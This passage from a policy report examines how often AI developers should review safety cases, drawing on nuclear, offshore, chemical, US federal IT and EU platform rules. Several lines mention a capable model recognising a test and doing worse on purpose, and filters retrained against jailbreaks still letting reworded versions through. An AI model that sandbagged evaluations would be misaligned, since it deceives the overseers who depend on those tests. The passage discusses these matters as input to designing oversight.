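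Detection delay matters more when a developer caps the share of time a premise may be false than when it minimises average cost. If the cap is 1% and one fault occurs every four years, a developer relying on fixed intervals alone must review every month. With signals that caught 75% of faults instantly, it could wait nearly four months between reviews. If those signals took two weeks, the faults they caught would use up about 0.7 percentage points of the 1% cap, and the developer would again have to review roughly every month.

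As long as p is below 1, some faults stay hidden until a scheduled review, so the formula always gives a finite interval. The developer can do without scheduled reviews only if signals catch every fault. In practice, the first scheduled review may fall after the model has been retired. In the example, this happens if a developer retires each model after two years and p is above about 94%. But a developer would need very good evidence for a figure that high. If it assumes 75% and signals catch nothing, it reviews every twelve months, and its total cost is only 25% above the minimum. If it assumes 99% and the true figure is 75%, it waits five years between reviews, and its total cost is 2.6 times the minimum.

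To estimate p, the developer has to count the faults its signals missed, and it finds those mainly through scheduled reviews. If it stops the reviews, nearly every fault it knows about will be one that a signal caught, so p will look close to 100% whatever its true value. Even with reviews, a developer with one fault every four years would have only about four cases to judge from after sixteen years.

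## What did nuclear plants, offshore platforms and chemical works settle on?

Operators of nuclear plants, offshore platforms and chemical works have had to choose review dates for decades. Most now follow a hybrid schedule, reviewing significant changes as they make them and the whole safety argument every five or ten years, even if they believe nothing has changed. The main exception is the United States, where the nuclear regulator relies on continuous inspection and doesn't require a ten-year review.

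| Regime | Longest gap between full reviews | What prompts work sooner | The regulator's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants, international guidance | About 10 years | Routine reviews, and special ones after major events | Agrees the scope, timing and standards in advance |
| Nuclear plants, UK | 10 years in guidance, no figure in the licence | Incidents and modifications | Can require its consent to a change, or halt it |
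| Nuclear plants, US | No full review | Inspection findings and problems at other plants | Inspects all the time and can order changes |
| Chemical sites, Great Britain | 5 years | Major accidents, new knowledge, significant changes | Receives the revised report |
| Offshore platforms, Great Britain | 5 years | Material changes or the regulator's order | Must accept material changes |
| Chemical works, US | 5 years | Any change except a like-for-like replacement | Leaves the employer to authorise changes |

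### Ten years for a reactor

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear agency, recommends a "periodic safety review" of each plant, typically every ten years. Its current guide is *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), usually known as SSG-25. A draft replacement, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, keeps the same interval. Under the draft, the operator examines fourteen "safety factors", including the condition of the equipment, emergency planning and safety culture. The operator compares the plant with current standards, not those in force when it opened, and then assesses how the findings combine.

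The whole process may take up to three years. A fault that only a full review can find would go undetected for an average of five years before the next review begins, and for up to three more before it ends.

The IAEA supports the ten-year interval with a list of things likely to change within a decade, not with a calculation. Standards and scientific knowledge change, small modifications add up, experienced staff leave, and a town or factory may appear next to the site. The agency also warns that with a longer interval, operators would lose the direct knowledge that people gained from the previous review. The square-root rule doesn't account for this loss, but a team that hasn't done a full reassessment for many years may do the next one badly, even if faults are rare.

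The IAEA advises against setting the review interval by refuelling cycles, even for designs where the operator replaces the whole reactor module, because other parts of the plant keep ageing. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it timed every review by model releases and forgot the filter and access controls it carries over from one model to the next.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets out the standard conditions for British nuclear sites in its *Licence condition handbook* (2017). Condition 15 requires the operator to review and reassess its safety cases periodically and systematically, but it gives no interval. ONR's *LC 15*, a guide for inspectors from December 2025, describes three tiers of review: a short one every year or at each planned shutdown, a full one every ten years, and an exceptional one after something like an incident. The guide gives the ten-year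 interval only as an example.

Condition 22 covers modifications, which ONR's *LC22* defines broadly to include repairs, temporary workarounds, software updates and edits to the safety case. The operator must classify each modification by its safety significance. One test for the top category is whether the change could substantially increase the radiological risk if badly designed or carried out. Another is a potential off-site dose above about 5 millisieverts, or roughly two years of natural background radiation. A change to one line of code could therefore belong in the top category. Frontier AI developers could likewise classify updates by the harm a mistake would do instead of by the amount of retraining.

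### Five years for chemical sites and platforms

In Great Britain, the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations apply to sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. Under regulation 10, *Review of safety reports*, the operator must review its safety report within five years of last sending it to the authorities. It must do so earlier after a major accident, or if new knowledge, including from near misses, justifies a review. It must also review the report before any physical modification that could have significant consequences for major accident hazards, and after any comparable change to how it manages safety, such as a reorganisation.

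In *COMAH Competent Authority Strategy for COMAH Regulation 8*, Beals (2004), an inspector at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), called the five-year review a "back-stop" for minor changes that triggered no review at the time but may matter together. He expected it to be fairly light if operators had reviewed the larger changes properly. An operator could restart the five-year clock early if it reviewed the whole report.

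Offshore platforms have the same limit under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, and the regulator can order a review at any time. According to HSE's *Thorough Reviews*, the regulator is most likely to do so if it fears the safety case no longer matches the platform. For a material change, the 2015 Regulations normally require the operator to submit a revised case at least three months ahead, and the revision takes effect only once the regulator accepts it. Acceptance doesn't restart the review period, because HSE assesses only the parts of the case that cover the change. By the same logic, an AI developer couldn't count a series of partial checks as a full reassessment.

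Operators can find it hard to tell which changes are material. The industry body OEUK publishes worked examples with a default answer for each. The regulations settle a few cases. Moving a production platform to a new location is always material, and work on a well never is.

The regulator checks material changes much more closely than five-yearly reviews. Under the Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *The Offshore Thorough Review Process And Summaries Inspection Guide* (2019), the regulator acknowledges the operator's summary of a review and considers it for inspection, but neither accepts nor assesses the review. The quality of the review therefore depends on the operator, which should examine the safety case's basic assumptions and might bring in people who don't maintain the case.

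Under the stricter 1992 regulations, a safety case lasted three years and the operator then had to resubmit it for acceptance, according to *New Safety Case Regulations for the offshore oil and gas industry*, a briefing by the law firm CMS. The 2005 regulations replaced this with a case that lasts for the life of the platform and is reviewed every five years. In *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, HSE told its inspectors that acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe" and that it is based on the information in the case, without verification.

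The US rule for chemical works, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, sets a different interval for each layer of protection. At least every five years, a team that includes someone with experience of the process must update the hazard analysis and confirm that it still matches the plant. Staff need refresher training at least every three years, and the employer must certify every year that the operating procedures are current.

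The employer must also consider the technical basis for any change and its effect on safety before making it. The only exemption is for a "replacement in kind", meaning a part that satisfies the same design specification. The exemption works for a pump because engineers can specify what a pump has to do. A new version of an AI model may match the old one on every benchmark and still behave differently in situations that no benchmark covers, so a developer should hesitate to treat it as a replacement in kind.

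### Why the United States has no ten-yearly review

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors for forty years and can then renew the licence for twenty years at a time. In its *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, the NRC mainly argues that a regulator should deal with a problem when it appears rather than wait for a scheduled review. Inspectors are at the plants every day, and the agency reviews each plant's performance every quarter. If one plant has a problem, the NRC can write to all the others or order changes. Operators must also report, at least every two years, the changes they made without prior approval.

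Licence renewal is the closest American equivalent to a periodic review, but it concentrates on the ageing of long-lived parts that don't move, such as the pressure vessel and piping. The NRC reasons that operators can more readily detect wear in active components through normal maintenance. The result resembles a hybrid schedule, although the fixed date may be forty years away.

In its draft, the IAEA allows for programmes that handle issues as they arise, and acknowledges that these can achieve the same results as a periodic review if they have enough scope, frequency, depth and rigour. They also let an operator improve a plant steadily instead of facing a long list of repairs once a decade. But the agency maintains that routine reviews are generally not comprehensive enough on their own. An inspector who deals with one issue at a time may never assess the combined effect of twenty modifications,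 an ageing cable and a shortage of experienced staff.

The disagreement is partly about which standard an old plant should meet. A periodic safety review compares the plant with current standards. The NRC starts from the plant's own licence and can impose a new requirement only after a formal "backfitting" review justifies it, which gives operators more certainty. When the NRC drafted its licence renewal rule in the early 1990s, it considered a comprehensive review that would bring plants closer to current standards. The rule it adopted in 1995 limits renewal to issues specific to the extra years of operation.

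Comparing an AI safety case with current standards requires the reviewer to ask whether its argument would be acceptable today. This could help with premises that were doubtful from the start, such as the one about stealth in Google DeepMind's safety case.

Continuous oversight also depends on the regulator's continued effort. NRC staff have asked the commissioners to approve changes to the inspection programme for "greater efficiency", partly in response to an executive order on reforming the agency. A proposed rule under the same order, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would revise safety oversight more widely. The inspection changes may direct attention to the most important risks, as the staff intend, but if they lead inspectors to miss more problems, there will be no ten-yearly review to catch them.

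### A postponed inspection at Davis-Besse

In early 2001, operators found dangerous cracks in nozzles on the reactor head (the lid of the pressure vessel) at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. That August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors for information about their nozzles, and wanted the most vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down sooner, but the agency accepted 16 February as a compromise shutdown date.

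When workers inspected the head, they found cracked nozzles and then a cavity about the size of a football. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than fifteen centimetres of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining, less than a centimetre thick, held back the reactor's high-pressure water. The plant stayed shut for two years. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced the agreement to wait.

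The postponement added about six and a half weeks to an exposure that had lasted several years. Keeping to the original deadline would have removed some risk, but most of the exposure came before anyone thought to look. Staff had seen rust-coloured deposits on the head during the 2000 refuelling but had not cleaned them all off. The Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, found in 2004 that the NRC's inspections and performance assessments had given an inaccurate picture of the plant.

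The case is evidence against relying on continuous oversight alone, but it doesn't prove that a ten-yearly review would have done better. The cavity grew within a few years, so it could easily have formed between two reviews. The event trigger that exposed it was the discovery of cracks at another company's plant. An AI developer would need a similar arrangement to learn about failures at its competitors, who may have commercial reasons to keep those failures quiet.

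### Do periodic reviews find what change control missed?

Experience with COMAH suggests that event triggers produce fewer reviews than regulators expect. Beals reported that in the first years of COMAH, the authorities received far fewer revised safety reports than they had expected. He thought operators were probably still reviewing their underlying risk assessments but not adding the results to the reports. He blamed the workload of the first submissions and confusion over what counted as a significant change. Some of the shortfall may also be because little had changed, since operators didn't have to tell the authorities when a review prompted by a change led to no revision.

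The problem seems to have continued. Five years later, Stoker (2009) complained in a trade article, *COMAH*, that operators were leaving their reviews until the last minute and that many didn't realise the regulation required more than a five-yearly review. This is one writer's impression, without figures. If change reviews were as rare as both accounts suggest, operators had more to find in their five-yearly reviews than the designers of those reviews intended. For that reason, Beals expected the first batch to take operators more effort than planned.

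The fixed dates also had a drawback. The first large group of COMAH reports came due in February 2005 and a bigger one a year later, and Beals feared a "hump" of work for operators and inspectors. Many operators also believed, wrongly, that they had to resubmit the entire report. A new law that gave all frontier AI developers the same first deadline could create a similar hump, especially if they depended on the same few outside reviewers.

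After an international mission suggested in 2010 that the NRC look at periodic reviews from other countries, its staff examined a sample of the summary reports. They concluded in 2015 that US oversight would have detected and corrected the plant-specific problems in those reports if they had occurred at US plants, so the agency changed nothing. This is weak evidence because the staff were judging their own system, they worked from summaries, and it is easier to believe you would have found a problem after someone else has described it.

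No regulator seems to have published a count of the problems that periodic reviews found after change control had missed them. Such a count would be very useful for estimating p, the share of faults that signals catch. A regulator that oversees dozens of plants sees far more faults than a single AI developer, and it could ask operators to record whether an earlier change review should have caught each fault that a periodic review finds. AI developers could start keeping the same record now and pool the results.

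### A safety case that nobody questioned

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all fourteen people on board. An independent review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot air duct. The danger had built up over about twenty years, as engineers fitted the original duct in the late 1960s, added a cooling system that used the same hot air around 1979, and made in-flight refuelling equipment permanent around 1989.

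A full reassessment is supposed to catch that kind of combination, and the Nimrod had been through one. In the years before the accident, BAE Systems, the Ministry of Defence and the consultancy QinetiQ produced or checked a safety case for the aircraft. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe, so they treated the case as paperwork. When BAE Systems handed over its work, about 40% of the hazards were still "open" and another 30% were "unclassified".

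More frequent reviews would not have helped if the same people had made the same assumption each time. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents, written mainly by the people who use the equipment, and suggested calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe.

Regulators still find superficial checking. In a 2025 list of offshore failings, HSE noted that independent verifiers often confirmed only that the operator had carried out its checks, not that the safety equipment was in good condition. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a reviewer who confirms that the break-in tests took place without asking whether passing them is still evidence of safety.

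### What is different about AI

Nuclear plants change slowly enough for a ten-year review interval to be reasonable. A reactor with a forty-year licence would have a full review after each quarter of that time. For an AI model retired after two years, a quarter of the lifetime is six months, and the IAEA's three-year limit for completing the review scales down to about eight weeks. Even the outside review of DeepMind's safety case took longer than that. Scaling by lifetime is crude, since attackers don't work more slowly on a model that will be in service for longer, but it shows that a developer would have to make most of the nuclear process much faster to copy it.

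Engineers also understand the hazards of these plants better than AI developers understand those of their models. A US chemical works begins its hazard analysis with the toxicity of each substance, the safe limits for temperature and pressure, and the maximum quantity on site. HSE asks offshore operators to count their oil and gas equipment at each thorough review, so that analysts can turn recorded leaks into leak frequencies. These frequencies provide an estimate of the fault rate L for at least some kinds of failure. AI developers have no comparable figure for safeguard failures per model per year. They also face people who deliberately look for weaknesses, so a low failure rate last year is less reassuring than it would be for a pipe.

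The regulators of these plants can stop work. ONR can halt a modification partway through, and operating an offshore platform without an accepted safety case is an offence. Davis-Besse showed that a regulator may hesitate to use such powers when a shutdown is expensive. A frontier developer in the United States can generally train and release a model without a regulator first accepting its safety argument, so it usually decides for itself whether an overdue or failed review stops work. It could adopt an expiry date, as in the 1992 offshore regulations, so that permission to use a model lapses on a fixed day unless someone renews the argument. A missed review would then take the model out of service.

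## Why did US agencies move from three-year to ongoing security authorization?

Before a US federal agency puts a computer system into service, a senior official reviews the evidence about its security and signs an "authorization to operate", accepting whatever risk remains. Circular A-130, a policy of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), used to require agencies to repeat this process at least every three years, and sooner after a significant change. In 2016 OMB replaced the three-year rule with "ongoing authorization", under which an agency checks its safeguards continually and the official reviews the results at an interval the agency chooses.

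The official works for the agency that runs the system, and usually controls the system's budget or is responsible for the work it supports. This is closer to an AI company approving its own model than to a regulator licensing a reactor. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the technical guidance. Its *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* lets the official delegate all the preparation to a deputy, but nobody else in the agency can accept the risk or sign the authorization.

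### Ninety-five thousand pages

In October 2009 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on what the three-year rule had achieved. John Streufert, who ran information security at the State Department, testified that the department had spent $133 million over six years on the required studies. The studies covered 150 major systems and filled 95,000 pages, at about $1,400 a page. Senator Thomas Carper put the cost to the whole government at about $1.3 billion a year, according to the hearing record, *More Security, Less Waste* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2010).

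Carper also said that three years of the State Department's reports had cost $38 million. If he and Streufert were counting the same things, the other three years cost about $95 million, or two and a half times as much. The first round may explain the difference, since The Foreign Service Journal (2005) reported that it took a team of 155 people. An AI developer's second full reassessment might likewise cost much less than its first.

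Streufert worried more about the age of the studies than about their price. He called them "extraordinarily accurate but out of date within days", and he expected the third 2,000-page study of one system to take eight months. With a study every three years, a weakness that only a study could find would go undetected for eighteen months on average before the next one began, and for up to eight more months before it ended.

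FEDweek reported that more than 90% of federal systems had the required authorization in fiscal 2007, and that OMB was aiming for 100%. But Gregory Wilshusen of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) told the hearing that OMB mostly measured whether agencies had put safeguards in place, not how well the safeguards worked.

Nobody at the hearing wanted to abolish the studies. Vivek Kundra, the federal chief information officer, compared them to the checks on an aircraft before its first flight. He thought they made somebody consider the risks before a system went live, but that agencies then neglected to monitor the system once it was running. Even Streufert said that the worst mistake would be to drop the studies before a stronger replacement was ready.

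### How ongoing authorization works

OMB directed NIST to write guidance on a replacement, and Dempsey, Ross and Stine (2014), in *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization*, set out the process. The 2016 circular from OMB then told agencies to move each system over once it was eligible. NIST's framework, as revised in December 2018, has the following steps:

1. Assessors examine every safeguard from scratch, in what NIST calls a "zero-based" review, and the official signs an initial authorization.
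2. The agency gives each safeguard its own checking frequency. NIST's guide to continuous monitoring, SP 800-137, has criteria for this, and safeguards that are likely to change get priority.
3. Automated tools check what they can, and people assess the rest by hand on a schedule. For all but the least critical systems, whoever produces and analyses the results must meet the agency's rules on independence.
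4. At a set frequency, the official reviews the results and decides whether the risk is still acceptable.
5. If a specified event occurs, the official reviews them immediately. This doesn't replace the next scheduled review.
6. If the event has pushed the risk above the agency's limit, the official can order a reauthorization, which may cover one problem or be as thorough as the first review.

The result is still a hybrid schedule, because step 4 happens at fixed intervals. But the agencies gave up the guarantee of a full reassessment every three years. After the first review, an agency may never again examine the entire system from scratch unless something goes wrong. The International Atomic Energy Agency warns of a similar gap when nuclear operators rely on routine reviews alone.

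Authorization also no longer lapses by itself, because a review frequency has replaced the termination date. If the official misses a review, the authorization continues until somebody notices and acts.

NIST lets a system leave the three-year cycle only if it has had its zero-based review and the agency already has a monitoring programme that checks the safeguards rigorously and often enough. It also says the move isn't practical unless a substantial part of the monitoring is automated, and suggests starting with the systems whose failure would do the least harm.

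An official who thinks the monitoring is too patchy can set a maximum period for the authorization, which brings back a fixed time limit like the old one. NIST also gives a breakdown in the monitoring as an example of a reason to reauthorize. Both rules fit the theory of combining signals with a fixed time limit.

NIST's suggested event triggers include new threats, changes in the supply chain, a rise in problems that monitoring finds, and a change of authorizing official. A new official has to review the evidence and then accept the risk in writing, set new conditions, or start a new authorization. This stops an agency from relying for years on the judgement of someone who has left. An AI developer could adopt the same rule for when a new executive becomes responsible for signing its safety argument.

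A change to the system counts as significant if it is likely to have a substantive effect on security or privacy. NIST's examples include a new operating system, a move to another building, and credible information that an attacker is targeting the agency. These count only if they are likely to have such an effect, and each agency sets its own criteria for deciding. After a significant change, assessors recheck only the safeguards it affects and reuse earlier results for the rest. This saves a lot of work, but somebody has to predict correctly which safeguards the change will affect.

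### The State Department's scanning programme

The State Department had built its own monitoring system, iPost, before most of this guidance existed. It scanned computers for some weaknesses at least every 36 hours and for unsafe settings twice a month. The programme assigned points to each weakness, up to 10 for a known software flaw, based on severity ratings in the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue. It then added up the points and gave every embassy and office a monthly grade from A+ to F.

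In the year to July 2009, the total score fell by nearly 90% at overseas sites and 89% at domestic ones, according to Streufert (2010), in *Federal Information Security*. It then stayed roughly level. The department already collected about 80% of the data to manage its computers, so much of it cost little to obtain.

Wilshusen told the 2009 hearing that GAO had not tested these figures. Two years later, GAO's *Information Security* (2011) confirmed that iPost had helped staff find and fix weaknesses faster. Of the 40 officials GAO surveyed, 34 rated it very or moderately helpful for identifying vulnerabilities. But the auditors also found that iPost covered only Windows computers on the department's main unclassified network, and left out routers, firewalls and databases. The department had chosen the ten things iPost measured because the data were readily available, and they did not include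 physical security or the vetting of staff.

Many scheduled scans also failed to reach the machines they were supposed to check. GAO looked at 120 weekly scans of fifteen sites over eight weeks in summer 2010.

| Share of a site's Windows computers that the scan checked | Share of weekly scans |
|---|---|
| All of them | 7% |
| 80% to 99% | 54% |
| 40% to 79% | About 11% |
| Less than 40% | 28% |

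At ten of the fifteen sites, the scanner checked nothing in at least one week. The department didn't have a firm count of its machines, since the totals in iPost's reports ranged from about 84,000 to 121,000.

The designers had anticipated missed scans and sensibly added penalty points for them, since a computer that nobody has checked is not known to be safe, but the penalty was small. A computer that went fifteen days without a vulnerability scan got 5 points, plus one for each further week. After seven weeks it had about as many points as a computer missing a single critical patch. A computer with a dozen serious flaws could therefore score better if it was never scanned.

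GAO warned that a falling score did not necessarily mean falling risk. The department curved the scores for fairness, moved points from one office to another when local staff couldn't fix a problem, and never adjusted the severity ratings to its own circumstances. It also graded people on their scores, which gave them a reason to work on whatever the scanner could detect. The 90% fall is fairly good evidence that administrators fixed most of the weaknesses iPost measured, but much weaker evidence that the department became 90% harder to break into, which nobody measured.

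The department also did not always act on iPost's results. It was supposed to send a warning letter to any site graded C− or below for three months in a row. In the year to March 2010, it sent letters to 62 sites, overlooked six others, and failed to send follow-up warnings to 33. It also did not use the results to update the network's security plan or its list of outstanding repairs. The official responsible for the authorization could therefore have been relying on documents that the department's scans had shown to be wrong. An AI developer would have the same problem if the people maintaining its safety argument never looked at the results of its nightly tests.

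The department replied that securing every area was "impossible and impracticable", in a letter quoted in Nextgov's *GAO raps State's computer security monitoring program* (2011). That is a fair defence of a tool for deciding what to fix first, but it doesn't justify giving up full reviews. The department still did them, reauthorizing the network every three years, and its security chief told GAO that iPost was not meant to replace that process entirely.

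Streufert's testimony also gives a rough idea of p, the share of faults that signals catch. When the department hired people to break into its systems, 80% of their successful attacks used flaws already listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which a scanner can look for. If p were 0.8, the square-root rule would lengthen a three-year interval to 6.7 years. The true share was probably lower, because many scans failed and scanning left out much of the equipment. The department learned of the other 20% of attacks only because it had people looking for ways to break in.

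### Cloud services and military software

FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government authorizes cloud services, kept more of the fixed schedule. Under its traditional rules, a provider submits vulnerability scans every month, and an outside assessor tests a core set of safeguards every year along with a share of the others. Every safeguard is still tested within three years, but without one enormous study. However, the assessor never sees the results for all the safeguards at once, so a dangerous combination of flaws is easier to miss.

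Cloud providers traditionally needed approval before making significant changes, and waiting for it could delay security improvements. In 2025 FedRAMP introduced rules that sort changes by type. Providers make routine, recurring changes without notifying anyone, report "adaptive" changes after making them, and give advance notice of "transformative" ones. Agencies have less opportunity to stop a bad change, and the provider decides which type each change is. An AI developer that sorted its own model updates this way would have an incentive to call them adaptive rather than transformative.

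FedRAMP 20x, a redesign that began in March 2025, relies more on automation. It replaces much of the written description of safeguards with "key security indicators" that software can test repeatedly. FedRAMP said it aimed to automate checks for more than 80% of its requirements.

The armed forces made a similar change because their programmers wanted to release new code far more often than anyone could reauthorize it. Rise8's *cATO Playbook* (2023) traces the practice to an Air Force memorandum of April 2018 on ongoing authorization for agile software, which is released in small, frequent updates. In February 2022 the Defense Department set three requirements for what it calls continuous authorization to operate: constant monitoring of the safeguards, an active defence against attackers, and a secure process for building the software. In effect, the official approves the team and its production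 process instead of each release. In September 2025 the department announced a new framework for managing cyber risk and criticised the existing one for relying on static checklists and manual work.

Approving the process makes sense if a sound process reliably produces sound software. This reasoning applies only weakly to AI, because two training runs that follow the same procedure can produce models with different abilities, and developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it after training.

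All of these schemes depend on the quality of the monitoring, so someone has to assess the monitoring too. Federal agencies' inspectors general, who are in-house auditors with some independence from management, rate it on a five-level scale. They generally consider a programme effective once it reaches the fourth level, "managed and measurable". An outside auditor could rate an AI developer's monitoring the same way before the developer used it to justify longer gaps between full reassessments.

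### Which AI evidence could a machine check?

Ongoing authorization became practical because software can collect much of the evidence about computer security. A scanner can detect a missing patch, a public database lists how serious the flaw is, the vendor usually supplies the fix, and a second scan confirms that it worked. Streufert pointed out that with these tools his staff could collect data 72 times as often as the three-year studies did.

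Streufert worked from a list of twenty critical safeguards that government and industry experts had drawn up. Only fifteen of them were suitable for automated checking, and in 2009 the department's scoring programme covered only four or five.

For the software-writing model, the possibilities vary from one premise to the next.

| Part of the safety argument | What software could check every night | What people would still have to judge |
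|---|---|---|
| Few people have access | Whether every active account belongs to an approved company | Whether those companies are who they claim to be |
| The safeguards hold | Whether the filter is running and still blocks known jailbreaks | Whether a new kind of jailbreak would work |
| The model lacks the dangerous skill | Its scores on the 200 break-in exercises | Whether the exercises resemble a real attack, and whether the model was trying |
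| Together, these make the release safe enough | Very little | Nearly all of it |

The premise about access is the easiest to check automatically, and federal methods apply almost unchanged. The same is true of protecting the model's weights (the files of numbers that make up the model) from theft, which is largely ordinary computer security.

Replaying known jailbreaks against the filter every night is much like scanning software for known flaws, but AI developers have no shared catalogue as complete as the National Vulnerability Database, and there is often no clean fix. A software patch usually closes one specific hole, while a filter retrained to block one jailbreak may still let a reworded version through. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence about attacks that are not on the list than a clean software scan would be.

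Test scores are hard to interpret for the skill premise because a capable model may recognise a test and do worse on purpose, whereas a computer does nothing to hide a missing patch. Running the exercises more often would not help, because repeating a review method does not reveal faults that the method cannot detect.

NIST lets an agency divide a system into segments and move them to ongoing authorization one at a time. A developer could do the same with the premises of its safety argument. It could put access and the known-jailbreak tests under continuous monitoring immediately, and keep a fixed time limit on the skill premise and on the reasoning that connects the three. If a nightly test failed to run, the developer would apply a penalty large enough that nobody would prefer a missing result to a bad one.

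## How has the EU's yearly plus pre-launch rule for online platforms worked?

A few years after US agencies gave up their three-year deadline, the European Union adopted a yearly one, plus an event trigger, for the largest online platforms and search engines. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), these services must assess the "systemic risks" they create at least once a year and before deploying "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services count as very large, using a threshold of 45 million average monthly users in the EU.

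Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to children, mental health, elections and public security. Most are very different from the catastrophes that frontier AI developers try to rule out, but the problem of when to reassess them is similar. Platforms change their software constantly and decide for themselves which changes are big enough to assess.

### The yearly cycle

| Duty | When it falls due |
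|---|---|
| First risk assessment | Four months after the Commission notifies the platform of its designation |
| Later risk assessments | At least once a year |
| Extra risk assessment | Before deploying a function likely to have a critical impact |
| Independent audit, at the platform's expense | At least once a year |
| Publication of the assessment, the audit report and the platform's response | Within three months of receiving the audit report |

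The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". According to the legal text in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), an opinion that isn't "positive" must include specific recommendations and a timeframe. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) explains that the platform then has to correct the problems, describe what it did in an implementation report and go through another evaluation. The Commission can also order measures in a public security or public health crisis, according to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025).

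Verfassungsblog (2022) compared the yearly interval to the rules for industrial production, and noted that human rights assessments are more commonly continuous. The pre-launch duty partly makes up for the long interval, because without it a feature launched on a random date would go unassessed for six months on average.

The public waits much longer, because the Digital Services Act requires a platform to send its assessment to the Commission promptly but lets it delay publication until three months after it receives the audit report. If the audit report comes a year after the assessment, publication can come fifteen months after the assessment. With an average wait of six months between a feature's launch and its assessment, the first public account of the feature's risks can come twenty-one months after launch.

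TikTok delivered its first risk assessment in September 2023. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) appeared eighteen months later, in March 2025. The Commission had the report from the start, so it could act sooner, and it opened formal proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 after preliminary investigations that drew on the report, according to JURIST's *European Commission launches formal proceedings against TikTok under Digital Services Act* (2024). The delay therefore weakens outside scrutiny much more than official supervision. An AI developer that published its safety arguments on this timetable would often be describing a model it had already replaced.

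### Who decides what is "critical"?

The law doesn't define "critical impact" or set a numerical threshold for it. The platform first judges whether a feature will have such an impact, before launch, and the Commission can disagree once it finds out about the feature. Nobody has to approve the launch, whereas a material change to a British offshore platform needs a regulator's acceptance.

The wording's one strength is that it concerns a change's effect on risk rather than its technical size. A scheme that awards points for watching videos may need little new code and still keep children on an app for hours. British nuclear operators classify modifications on the same principle.

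However, a platform has to guess the result of an assessment to know whether it must do one. A short screening of every new feature would help, but Article 34 doesn't mention one. The article also refers to a critical impact on "the risks identified", which could mean only the risks the platform found in its own assessments. On that reading, a platform that overlooked a risk in its yearly report would have no reason to ask whether a new feature made it worse. A broader reading would cover every kind of risk the article lists.

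Like cloud providers that classify their own changes under FedRAMP, platforms have an incentive to choose the lighter label. Calling a feature critical may delay the launch and gives the Commission a document it could later use against the platform. A platform that calls the feature routine is fined only if the Commission notices and proves a breach. The fine can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which is a serious threat to any company that expects enforcement, but the two best-known cases have not led to a fine so far.

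### TikTok Lite

TikTok Lite was a separate version of the TikTok app that launched in France and Spain in spring 2024. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission feared that the scheme would encourage addictive behaviour, especially in children.

On 17 April the Commission asked TikTok for its risk assessment and gave it one day to reply. TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards programme, according to the press release reproduced in CDE Almería's *European Commission initiates second formal procedure against TikTok* (2024). TikTok itself suspended the programme two days later.

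The case ended on 5 August, 105 days after it opened. The Commission made legally binding TikTok's promises to withdraw the programme permanently and not to launch another that got around the withdrawal (European Commission, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024). It made no finding of breach and imposed no fine, according to Communications Daily's *EC Closes TikTok DSA Case After Platform Ends Lite Rewards Program* (2024). The case got the programme off the market quickly but gave other platforms no ruling on what counts as a critical impact.

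TikTok may have done some assessment before the launch. Mateescu (2025), in *Document related to the COMMISSION DECISION of 5.8.2024 Tik Tok*, a request for access to Commission papers, quotes the August decision as mentioning a "Critical Impact Risk Assessment" dated 31 March 2024. TikTok told the Commission that this document contained the results of a preliminary pre-launch assessment. The order of events is hard to confirm because Communications Daily dates the launch to March and the Commission dates it to April. But the document's title suggests that TikTok had at least considered whether the programme met the threshold. The Commission complained that TikTok had launched without a prior "diligent" assessment and had not supplied the report, which would also fit a company that did a poor assessment and did not share it.

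The pre-launch duty didn't stop the launch, but it made enforcement much faster. The Commission didn't have to show that the rewards had made anyone addicted. It suspected a breach because TikTok couldn't produce the report, and it threatened a suspension because of the missing report and the risk to users' mental health. TikTok's next yearly assessment wasn't due until late summer, at least four months after the programme stopped. An AI regulator could use the same test, since asking a developer for the safety argument behind a recent release takes far less expertise than judging whether the release was safe.

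### Grok on X

X, formerly Twitter, has been building the AI chatbot Grok into its platform since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Users can generate text and images with it and ask for background on posts. In late 2025 and early 2026, users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, to undress them or put them in sexual poses. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

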